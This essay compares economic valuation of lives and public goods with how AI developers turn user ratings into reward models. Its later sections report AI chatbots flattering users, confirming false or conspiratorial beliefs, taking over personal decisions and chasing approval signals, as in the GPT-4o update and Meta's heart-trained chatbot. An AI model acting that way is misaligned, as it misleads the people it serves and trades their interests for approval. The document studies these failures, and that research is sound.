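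In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson objects that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. They properly use some goods for their own purposes and trade them when something better comes along. But they also respect other people, love their friends and may feel awe at a forest, and none of these attitudes amounts to wanting to own or use what they value. Refusing to sell a friendship is therefore different from setting a very high price on it. On Anderson's view, an analyst who compares a forest's price with the price of timber leaves out people's reasons for protecting the forest.

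Anderson also doubts that wages show what workers' safety is worth to them. A man may take a dangerous job because he has children to feed and sees no other responsible choice. An analyst can learn something about his options from his extra pay, but the worker may never have thought of himself as selling part of his safety. He also made no decision about other people's drinking water, though an agency may use his wage to decide how much poison to allow in it.

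### Why governments keep putting prices on things

Sunstein replies that officials can't avoid valuing lives. Suppose a transport department has $100 million to spend. Barriers at railway crossings would save a life for every $2 million, and a new sprinkler system would save one for every $50 million. The money would save fifty people if spent on barriers and two if spent on sprinklers. Once the department decides how much safety to buy, it has valued a life at least roughly, whether or not it writes down a number.

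He is right that an agency should compare what different measures cost for each life they save. That doesn't mean the acceptable cost has to come from wages or bids. A legislature could debate and choose a figure, which would be a judgment by citizens in Sagoff's sense.

An agency can compare ways of providing some goods without pricing the goods themselves. HM Treasury recommends cost-effectiveness analysis for most defence projects because analysts can't put a price on national security. They take the goal as given and look for the cheapest way to reach it. This helps a government choose between two radar systems, but not decide whether the money should go to radar or hospitals.

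Officials can also use evidence about well-being that doesn't require people to say what they would pay. HM Treasury lets analysts use people's ratings of their own life satisfaction to estimate how much it varies with things like unemployment or green space. But analysts still convert these differences into pounds, and someone who has got used to poor conditions may report being satisfied with them.

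Voting, the most obvious alternative to willingness to pay, is a poor measure of how strongly people feel. In a referendum on the early flights, a passenger who would save half an hour a few times a year has as much say as a resident who would lose sleep every morning. If passengers outnumbered residents by one and everyone voted in their own interest, the flights would go ahead. Willingness to pay does vary with how strongly people feel, but also with how much money they have.

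Sagoff could answer that citizens aren't supposed to vote for their own convenience. Before they vote, they can listen to the residents and ask whether it is fair to wake them. Some passengers would probably change their minds, but others might not, and people rarely get to vote on one airport's timetable. It seems reasonable to use bids as one piece of evidence in such a debate, as long as the total alone doesn't settle the decision.

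Refusing to put a price on a benefit can also make it easier to ignore. In January 2026 EPA published a rule on emissions from gas turbines and said it would stop assigning dollar values to the health benefits of cleaner air while it looked for better methods. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), EPA thought its earlier figures had implied more certainty than the evidence supported. It would still report how far emissions fell, and a spokeswoman said the agency could consider health effects without monetising them.

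Critics accused EPA of valuing lives at nothing. Mondaq's *There's No Such Thing As "Cost" Analysis Or "Benefit" Analysis* objects more carefully that any decision to regulate, or not to, implies a view about whether the benefits are worth the cost, so officials should state that view openly. The change affects the limits themselves less than the headlines suggested, because the Clean Air Act requires EPA to set standards without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of health benefits.

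EPA dropped the figures on the grounds that they were uncertain, whereas Sagoff and Anderson object to pricing the benefit because they think some goods should be judged in another way. Uncertainty is a reason to publish a range rather than omit the figures. If an agency gives costs in dollars and health benefits only in tons of pollution, readers can't easily tell whether the rule is worth its cost.

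### What the official guidance requires

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues guidance, called Circular A-4, on how agencies should analyse regulations. Under the 2003 version, agencies should describe separately who gains and who loses. In November 2023 OMB replaced it with a version that also let agencies calculate net benefits with weights based on income.

OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) says that an agency using weights has to count both sides of any transfer. Without weights, moving £100 from a passenger to a resident leaves the total unchanged, because the cost and the benefit are both £100. With the weights from the flights example, the same transfer adds more than £200 to the total. Leaving the transfer out would miss this gain, and counting only the money the resident received would overstate it.

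The think tank Equitable Growth (2023) had supported weighting while OMB was drafting the new circular, arguing that traditional analysis could overlook harm to poorer Americans. In *Advice on Guidance*, his review of the draft, Blomquist recommended that agencies base their main estimate on conventional market values and show the effects on different groups alongside it. Officials could then see how much efficiency they were giving up to help a particular group.

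Agencies had little time to try the weights. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025. On 31 January 2025, President Trump issued the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, which directed OMB's director to revoke the new version and bring back the 2003 one. OMB did so in February. In April its director, Russell Vought, also restored the 1992 guidance on federal spending programmes (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

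The British guidance, which HM Treasury last updated in February 2026, still includes weights, but analysts who use them must also show the unweighted results. If a project is meant to redistribute money, or has very large effects on who gains and who loses, they must estimate how it affects the well-being of each group. To value reductions in the risk of death, they use an average from representative samples of the population, so a poor person's safety counts for as much as a rich person's.

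HM Treasury also tells officials not to reject a project just because its benefits are less than a fixed multiple of its costs. A project can be worthwhile even if its measured benefits are smaller than its costs, because it may have important benefits that analysts can't price. In the early flights example, a minister who asked for weights would see an unweighted gain of £400,000 beside a weighted loss of £1.07 million, and would have to decide which mattered more. An American official working under the 2003 circular would see the unweighted gain, with a separate note that the people under the flight path are poor.

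## What do user ratings of AI answers measure?

Officials who price safety can start from something people gave up, such as the extra pay that workers turn down when they choose a safer job. Developers of AI systems rarely have such evidence, because users typically pay a flat monthly fee or nothing, rather than a price for each answer. Developers instead ask people which answers they like and train their systems to produce more like them.

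### From a comparison to a trained system

A developer usually shows people two answers to the same request and asks which is better. The developer then fits a preference model, which gives every answer a score. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the standard formula, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, is

chance that a rater prefers A to B = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where e is about 2.718. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Fitting the model runs the calculation backwards. If 73 out of 100 raters chose A, the developer adjusts the model until A scores about one point more than B. Only the gap matters, since scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. The preference model is usually a language model altered to produce a number instead of text, so it can score answers that nobody has rated.

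The developer then trains the AI system to write answers that score highly. In one method, the system writes four answers to a request, the preference model scores them, and training makes the system more likely to write answers like the highest-scoring one. A penalty keeps the system's writing from changing too much. Other methods skip the preference model and train the system directly on the comparisons.

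Besides collecting human ratings, developers now write specifications of how a system should behave and use other AI models to judge its answers. They can combine these sources with the ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) explains that OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models how to apply the company's principles.

Companies collect ratings from paid annotators, who compare answers under written guidelines, and from users of the product, who leave thumbs and emojis. An annotator judges every pair she gets but seldom needs either answer. For example, she may compare two replies about a rash when she has no rash herself. A user knows what he needed the answer for, but he usually doesn't rate it.

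Meta has trained a chatbot on both kinds of rating. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes three models that scored the chatbot's answers. Two learned from annotators, one about helpfulness and one about safety, and the third predicted whether a user would put a heart on the answer. The researchers kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on hearts. In a live test, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. The chatbot's tone became bubblier, and its helpfulness score fell further as the weight on hearts rose. When the researchers pushed too hard for hearts, the chatbot began ending its messages with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!"

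### A rating has no budget

Users pay nothing to rate an answer, so how much a dollar is worth to them (λ in the pharmacy example) doesn't affect the ratings, and a rich user's approval counts for no more than a poor user's.

But a budget also forces people to show what matters more to them. A food bank that bids high for chicken has fewer shares left for pasta. Users have no budget for thumbs-up ratings, so they can give one to every answer they like. A man who gets a decent soup recipe and a woman who learns that her chest pain needs an ambulance may each give one, and the two ratings count the same. Asking a user to compare two answers forces a choice, but it doesn't record how much the choice mattered.

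On a scale from 0 to 100, two people who are equally satisfied with an answer may rate it 80 and 60. Robbins's doubts about comparing two people's satisfaction apply to their ratings too. Researchers can partly avoid the problem by comparing only the same person's ratings of different answers.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared ratings with bids. They went back to 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots two years earlier for a dataset called PRISM. Each person talked to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which, then rated and ranked them. Participants also stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each version, up to $10, under the same random-price rule as the water filters in Ghana. In 72.3% of cases, the version a person rated highest also got their highest bid.

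The bids were hypothetical, so nobody's budget limited them, and real payments might have agreed with the ratings less often. Even so, 72.3% is about as much agreement as one could expect, given that Kirk and colleagues found that a person's ratings and their own ranking from the same session had the same favourite only 68.8% of the time.

People's behaviour during the conversations was a weaker guide. The version they wrote to first, or wrote to most, matched the favourite in their ratings, rankings or bids only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for picking at random among the four versions. The researchers also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read each participant's conversations and give feedback as that person. Its feedback came close to the overall order of the four versions but picked the individual's favourite only 40.1% of the time.

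### Who bothers to rate

Ratings give more weight to people who are more willing to click. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) analysed nine weeks of records from a coding assistant used inside Google. A random sample of 372 regular users had about 6,300 conversations, containing about 36,000 turns. They clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 turns (0.6%), in about 2% of the conversations.

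The developers reacted much more often in words than with the thumbs. An automated classifier labelled about 7% of turns as negative in tone, including complaints such as "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!", and 1% as positive. It agreed with human readers only three-quarters of the time, but Google would still have missed most of these reactions if it had looked only at the thumbs.

Differences in how often helped and misled people leave ratings can reverse the overall result. Suppose an answer helps 900 people and misleads 100. If 1% of the people it helps click thumbs-up and 20% of the people it misleads click thumbs-down, the developer sees 9 thumbs up and 20 down, even though the answer helped 90% of people. If the people it misleads don't notice the mistake, they may click thumbs-up instead, and the developer would see only positive ratings.

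Users of Meta's chatbot put hearts on about 0.1% of its messages. The hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to say goodbye. Training a system on hearts therefore gives it a lot of feedback on pleasant farewells but very little on practical tasks such as tax returns. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week. But people may also return to something they regret using, like the man who regretted scrolling until 11:40.

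The design of the product also affects who rates. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 products that ask users for feedback on AI features and found that the feedback tools were often hard to find or confusingly worded. On compar:IA, a French government website that people visit specifically to compare chatbots, visitors cast a final vote in 36% of conversations.

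Users who don't rate an answer may still have a strong opinion of it. In *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people privately noted their thoughts while talking to a chatbot. One inexperienced traveller asked for help preparing for a conference trip and got a standard checklist. She found it generic, but her next message only asked for a more structured breakdown. A developer reading the conversation would have seen a follow-up request and no complaint.

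Money can still affect ratings indirectly by limiting who uses the product. If only people who can afford a subscription use a chatbot, only they can rate it, and their ratings won't measure what it could do for anyone else.

### Pooling people who want different things

Even if everyone rated every answer, a developer would still have to combine their ratings. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes what happens when a preference model learns from many people's ratings without data on who gave which rating. The paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rating but isn't among the model's inputs, and its first example is the rater's income.

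A company runs a chatbot that advises students applying to American colleges. It asks its customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, a government grant for students from low-income families. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather see something else, so training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. This saves most students a little reading, but it could leave the poorer ones unaware of a way to pay for college.

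Suppose 80 of every 100 customers have high incomes. Seeing the information lowers the well-being of each of these 80 by 1 unit and raises that of each of the other 20 by 50 units, so including it produces a net gain of 920 units (20 × 50 − 80 × 1). But 80% of raters prefer the answer without it, so the preference model scores that answer about 1.39 points higher. The scores would be the same if each of the other 20 gained 5,000 units.

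Bids could give the same result for a different reason. Suppose a dollar is worth 3 units to the poorer students and 0.1 to the richer ones, as with the patients at the pharmacy. The 20 poorer students would pay about $17 each to see the information, or $333 in total. The 80 richer students would pay $10 each to avoid it, or $800. The comparisons leave out how much the grant matters to the poorer students, and the bids understate it because those students have little money.

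With more than two answers, the pooled scores do reflect some of this strength of feeling. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if raters compare every pair equally often and there is enough data, the model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is each answer's average share of wins against the others. Suppose someone asks whether to leave a job, and five raters compare a blunt answer, an answer with a few caveats and an answer with many. Three raters want as few caveats as possible. The other two like a few caveats best and the blunt answer least.

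| Answer | Wins against blunt | Wins against a few caveats | Wins against many caveats | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| A few caveats | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Many caveats | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The blunt answer beats each of the others by three votes to two, but the answer with a few caveats gets the highest score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can reject an option that would beat every other one head to head. Here the result seems reasonable, because everyone ranks the winner first or second and two people rank the blunt answer last. The problem is that the blunt answer would have won if the developer had never generated the answer with many caveats.

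The rule also rewards dishonesty. If the three raters who want the blunt answer falsely claim to prefer many caveats to a few, the average for a few caveats falls to 40% and the blunt answer wins.

Pooling ratings can also mix answers to different questions. In a public dataset from Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful answer in one half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested preference models on requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness ratings scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of these requests. The figure was 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness ratings and 25.1% for one trained on both.

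Pooling does less damage when people's differences are like random noise that affects every answer in the same way. The preference model then ranks answers by their average value, as a utilitarian would want. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover that average from comparisons alone, however many it has. They also think it could be quite dangerous for a system to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences, so they don't conclude that strong preferences should always win.

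In *PRISM-X*, a chatbot that learned from everyone's earlier ratings together seemed to do nearly as well as one that also learned to adapt to each person's own. On a 100-point scale, people rated the pooled version 4.3 points above the original chatbot and the personal version 5.8 points above it, so most of the gain came from what people had in common. But these are averages over conversations on subjects the participants mostly chose themselves. A system could do well on this test and still leave out the Pell Grant, because few people would ask about paying for college and fewer still would need the grant.

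### Length, lists and refusals

Researchers can also use the original PRISM data to compare what people said they valued with what they rated highly. In late 2023, participants first stated how important qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety were to them. They then wrote prompts, saw answers from up to four models at once and rated each answer. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people.

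They used a simple stand-in to measure each quality in the text of the answers. For "factual and informative", they counted numbers and capitalised words. For "helpful and relevant", they measured how close the answer's meaning was to the prompt's. They also measured features that the survey hadn't asked about, including length, formatting and language typical of a refusal.

| Feature of the answer | Change in rating for an increase of one standard deviation |
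|---|---|
| Length | +5.6 points |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.7 points |
| Lists and headings | +1.9 points |
| Coherence | +1.6 points |
| Cautions and caveats | about 0 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.1 points |

Features left out of the survey explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the proxies for the qualities included in it. All of these measures, the model that wrote the answer, and the answer's position on the screen together explained only about a quarter of the variation.

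The effect of length may partly reflect real quality. PRISM's researchers told the models to keep answers under 50 words, and at that length a few more words can add something useful. Today's chatbots write much longer answers, and people may not reward another paragraph in the same way. The researchers also didn't vary length at random, so longer answers may have been better in ways that Chen and colleagues didn't measure.

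Training a chatbot on user ratings can make its answers longer, because people tend to prefer longer answers. Among the opening answers in *PRISM-X*, each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a person would pick an answer by 1.57. The versions trained on ratings wrote opening answers that averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original chatbot, and their lead in the ratings shrank once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. These versions were also more flattering, which people favored too.

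Heart ratings create a similar problem for refusals. Meta's model for predicting hearts gave low scores even to justified refusals, because users seldom give a heart to an answer that turns them down. Filtering the data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety score to offset the low scores.

### Do people know what they want from an answer?

Chen and colleagues used stand-ins for the qualities people said they valued, such as numbers and names for facts. By these measures, people's stated priorities hardly matched their ratings. People who said facts were especially important to them didn't rate answers full of numbers and names noticeably higher. This doesn't necessarily mean that people don't know what they want, or that they say one thing and reward another.

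Chen and colleagues then measured the same qualities in a different way, using participants' judgments after each conversation of how factual, creative or safe their chosen answer was. They averaged these judgments to give each of the 21 models a profile, such as high on creativity and lower on safety. They built the profiles from half of the participants and tested them on the other half, so nobody's own opinion of a model could create the match.

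With this measure, stated priorities did match ratings. People who cared more than others about creativity, relative to other qualities, gave relatively higher ratings to models that other people found creative. The reward for a quality rose by about 0.9 rating points on average for each standard deviation of extra importance, compared with about 0.1 when the researchers used the stand-ins. When they paired each priority with the profile for a different quality, the match disappeared.

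People's priorities failed to predict their ratings under only one of the two measures, the one that used stand-ins, so the failure can't simply be due to people not knowing what they wanted. The stand-ins failed mainly because most of them didn't capture what readers perceive. Readers hardly saw answers with more numbers and names as more factual, though they did see longer answers that way. Counting capital letters is therefore a poor way to measure someone's taste for facts.

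The match is modest, though, and may have other explanations. The profiles describe whole models, not individual answers, and averaging many opinions makes them more reliable than a measure of a single text. Models that scored well on one quality also tended to score well on the others. Chen and colleagues still found a match after removing this overall tendency, but it was smaller.

A person who knows she wants accuracy can also misjudge which answers are accurate. Nobody in this analysis checked the facts. If longer answers look more factual to her, she may reward length while trying to reward truth. Her rating then depends on her beliefs as well as her preferences, as Hausman said of choices in general. A developer who treats the rating as a measure of preference alone will train the system to give answers that look accurate, even if they aren't.

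Participants could comment in their own words after each conversation, and their concrete requests were also informative. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even in later conversations, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. Their priorities among abstract qualities such as creativity and safety didn't predict how much weight they gave length.

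### The same words on a different screen

A rating can also depend on things outside the text. Chatbots normally display an answer word by word as they write it. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), by the same three researchers, uses an accident on compar:IA to test whether this affects people's votes.

Visitors to the site send one prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. In March 2026 the site began storing answers to save money. If a model had already answered the same prompt, the site chose at random whether to get a fresh answer or replay a stored one. Its developers meant the replay to appear at the same pace as a fresh answer, but a fault shortened the pauses. A typical replay finished in 0.3 seconds, while a typical fresh answer took 4.3 seconds.

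Excluding ties, replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning a vote by 25.8 percentage points. Differences in wording don't explain this, because among 265 texts that received non-tied votes in both forms, the same text won 57% of the time when it unfolded on screen and 29% when it appeared at once. The site's designers had expected the opposite, since they thought faster answers might seem more fluent or reliable.

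Visitors could also give reasons for their votes. When a text appeared all at once, they were 12 percentage points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect than when the same text appeared gradually. An answer that appears instantly may look as if less work went into it, or people may skim it, but the votes don't show which explanation is right.

Many of the repeated prompts were simple questions, such as the capital of France, and the result is based on 1,005 decisive votes. But the penalty for replays was larger for long answers than for short ones. Some of the penalty came from the contrast with an answer still being written next to the replay. When both answers were replays, each still got fewer thumbs-up than fresh answers did, but the drop was about half as large.

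A preference model trained on these votes would receive only the text, so the display would be hidden context, like the students' income. The model would give the same text a lower score if more visitors had happened to see it as a replay. Someone measuring the whole experience of using a chatbot could reasonably count the display as part of it, but that wouldn't justify calling a text incorrect because it arrived quickly.

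The votes also failed to capture how much users minded waiting. Among answers that appeared gradually on screen, the researchers detected no effect of speed on the vote. But for each doubling of the wait for the first pair of answers, visitors were 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question. When both answers are slow, a visitor's vote for either one doesn't record that the wait put her off.

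## Do people rate highly the AI answers they later regret?

A man tells a chatbot that he skipped his brother's wedding over an old quarrel and asks whether he was wrong. The chatbot says he did what was right for him, and he clicks thumbs-up. A year later the brothers still aren't speaking, and the man wishes the chatbot had asked how his brother felt. AI researchers call this kind of answer sycophantic because it agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

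The fear that ratings train AI systems to flatter people combines three claims: people rate flattering answers highly, those answers harm them, and they would withdraw the rating on reflection. Each needs its own evidence. For example, a man might rate a flattering answer highly, lose his brother partly because of it, and still think years later that it was good advice. His rating would then match his later view, so anyone who objected to the answer would have to point to the harm.

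### Ratings on the spot

The best evidence that people rate flattery highly comes from three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Voters had sided against the poster in every dispute used, but participants didn't know that. Each participant read one answer, which either endorsed or disapproved of the poster's actions. In the live-chat experiment, people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to either endorse or disapprove of their actions.

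The table shows how much difference an endorsing answer made, in points on a 7-point scale.

| Experiment | Quality of the answer | Feeling of being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone (804 people) | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, supposedly human or AI adviser (801 people) | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own dispute, live chat (800 people) | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

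Participants rated endorsing answers about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the adviser more and said they were more likely to come back. A warm tone had no clear effect on quality ratings, so people seem to have liked the endorsement itself.

Cheng and colleagues say that people preferred the sycophantic chatbot, but each participant got answers from only one kind of chatbot, so nobody chose between them. The experiments also had no neutral answer for comparison, so some of the gap in ratings may come from people marking down an answer that criticized them rather than marking up one that flattered them. The researchers had tried neutral answers and found that readers often took them as approval.

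Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar pattern in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The researchers used a language model to flag conversations that could lead users to believe something false, or in which users handed over a moral judgment or a personal decision. For example, a chatbot might agree that a user's colleagues are spying on him, call a user's boyfriend a narcissist, or write every message a user sends to a woman he is dating.

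The researchers then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these three problems had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern was the same across subjects.

This fits the experiments but is weaker evidence about flattery. Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by flattering them, but a chatbot can take over a decision without flattery. A user who asks for a message to send to a date may click thumbs-up just because he got one. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer.

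### What happened to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were probably only part of the cause. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked helpful alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, and neither of its posts about the episode reports an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other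 changes.

Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. The results of its standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and a week after the release it said this was "the wrong call".

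By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as the company had hoped. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

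In the second post, on 2 May, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to holding back a model if its behaviour raised concerns, even if users in a trial liked it, and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It kept thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it still considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

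### What a preference model passed on

A developer can also train a preference model on more than users' approval, and such a model may reproduce less of users' preference for flattery. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had a language model generate 3,600 conversations in which a user invited the chatbot to confirm a claim or take over a decision, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a bad response. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each.

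The researchers drew sets of answers from the 32, took the one the preference model ranked highest in each, and checked how often it confirmed the claim or took over the decision. They repeated this with larger and larger sets. Suppose half of all the answers do one of these things. If the preference model always ranked such answers below the others, one would come top in a set of four only when all four were of that kind, which happens about 6% of the time. If it always ranked them above the others, one would come top about 94% of the time. If it ranked them no differently from the others, one would come top half the time, however large the set.

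Anthropic's preference model behaved much like the indifferent one. The share of bad answers changed little as the sets grew. Training on its scores therefore shouldn't make a chatbot much more likely to take over people's decisions, but it wouldn't correct a chatbot that already does. The researchers used artificial prompts that they had selected to be difficult, so the test provides little evidence about ordinary use.

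### How often chatbots side with the user

To measure how common flattery is, Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models a total of 11,587 prompts. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some prompts were r/AmITheAsshole posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. They also endorsed 47% of the actions on a list that included self-harm, lying about having sent documents and forging a supervisor's signature.

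These percentages leave out answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly disapproved of the action. A typical model took a clear side on only about 885 of 3,027 general requests for advice. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, and current chatbots may behave differently.

*Science* published the study and, in July 2026, a letter about it by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's objection that highly rated online comments and expert advice may be a poor guide to how people talk in real life, where they also flatter each other. A friend who hears about the missed wedding may well take the man's side.

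Cheng and colleagues answered in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on what people use a chatbot for. Many users treat it as a neutral outsider, so the researchers compared it with people who had no stake in the dispute. They got similar results with paid online workers instead of Reddit voters. They accept that nobody knows whether comparing chatbots with friends would widen or narrow the gap.

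Meng's objection is about whether chatbots flatter more than people do, so it doesn't affect the experiments, which compared two kinds of answer directly. But Meng also warns that a less flattering chatbot might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use. Someone who needs comfort after a death could be worse off with a chatbot trained to challenge everything she says.

### What flattery does to people

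In the experiments, answers that endorsed participants' actions made them surer they were right and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. In messages they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault when the chatbot had disapproved of their actions, compared with 50% when it had endorsed them. This may be because the endorsing answers mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

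Participants trusted an answer less when they were told it came from an AI system than when they were told it came from a human, but it changed their minds just as much. People who thought the adviser was objective were more strongly affected, and participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

Whether this counts as harm depends on who was in the wrong. In the imagined disputes, the forum's vote is some independent evidence that the person owed an apology. The live chats had no such check. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, partly to avoid distressing anyone. A woman who told her flatmate off for reading her letters may have had nothing to apologise for, in which case the disapproving chatbot would have misled her. The live-chat experiment therefore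 shows that a chatbot's verdict influences people, but not how often it misleads them.

It also measured only people's intentions, immediately after the chat. Some of those who felt less like apologising may still have apologised the next morning.

Later studies suggest other kinds of harm. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research in which sycophantic answers changed people's decisions, and in which medical chatbots gave more false information when they deferred to users. It also cites evidence that people are unlikely to notice sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) concerns a slower change in how people feel about dealing with one another.

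Some of the 1.5 million Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues sampled from one week in December 2025 appear to have done serious damage. There were users who came to believe in elaborate conspiracies that Claude had confirmed, and some of them then ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or lost money. In about 720 conversations (0.048%), the researchers found signs that the user had adopted a false belief.

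Less extreme cases were much more common when people talked about their private lives. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software. These figures are rough. The language model that rated the conversations came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels.

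### Did anyone take the rating back?

The man who skipped the wedding gave the answer a thumbs-up within seconds but had regrets a year later. To find out how common this is, researchers would have to ask people to rate flattering answers and then rate the same answers again much later, which none of these studies did.

The closest evidence in Anthropic's data comes from a small group of users who came back to complain. Some had sent an ex-partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, and then told Claude things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". In the December sample, Sharma and colleagues found about 270 conversations (0.018%) with signs that the user had acted against their own values. Rated conversations with these signs had a much lower share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

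This shows that, as expected, people who express regret tend to give low ratings. It doesn't show that anyone changed a rating, because the researchers had no earlier rating of the same conversation. They also used regret as one of the signs to find these conversations, so the group was bound to include many unhappy users. Someone who regretted a message but never told Claude wouldn't be in the group, and might have left a thumbs-up on the day the message was written.

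Users who had adopted false beliefs, by contrast, mostly went on believing what Claude had confirmed, and their conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A man who thinks a chatbot has exposed a plot against him may be just as grateful to it a month later, so asking him to rate the answer again would not reveal the problem unless he had learned the truth in the meantime.

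### Eight people, two days later

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate the same chatbot answers twice. Eight people installed a browser extension that detected chatbot conversations about subjects such as travel, shopping and homework, and prompted them to rate the answers. If a participant later opened an email on the same subject that shared enough words with the conversation, the extension showed the answer again and prompted them for new ratings.

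Over two weeks the extension recorded 182 conversations and collected both sets of ratings for 71 of them. The second set came an average of 44 hours after the first. Participants changed their rating of how much they trusted an answer in 40 of the 71 cases, and lowered it in 32 of those. When ratings of accuracy and clarity changed, they also mostly fell.

One participant, an estate agent, had asked ChatGPT about a workplace policy and confidently passed the answer on to her colleagues. When one of them told her the policy no longer existed, she checked, found he was right and lowered her rating of the answer. A teaching assistant instead raised his ratings for accuracy and relevance after reading several papers about a project he had discussed with a chatbot.

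The fall in trust had a p-value of 0.045, which means that if nothing had really changed, a shift at least this large would turn up by chance about 4.5% of the time. But trust was one of five qualities the researchers tested, and the only one with a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. With five independent tests and no real change, the chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05 is about 23%.

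The effective sample is also smaller than 71 ratings, because the researchers probably compared people rather than individual ratings. All 29 changes in the clarity ratings were downward, and the p-value would have been far below the reported 0.068 if each change had counted as separate evidence. A common version of the test gives 0.068 when four people all move in the same direction. Comparing people is sensible because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other, but it means the result for trust depends on at most eight people.

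Even if trust did fall, the cause is uncertain. Someone who first rates an answer five out of five can only repeat the score or lower it. Being asked to reflect may also make people more critical, whatever happened in between. Gebreegziabher and colleagues note that a related email doesn't prove that the person had acted on the answer. 69% of the conversations were about homework, where an answer is more likely to disappoint because it was wrong than because it was flattering.

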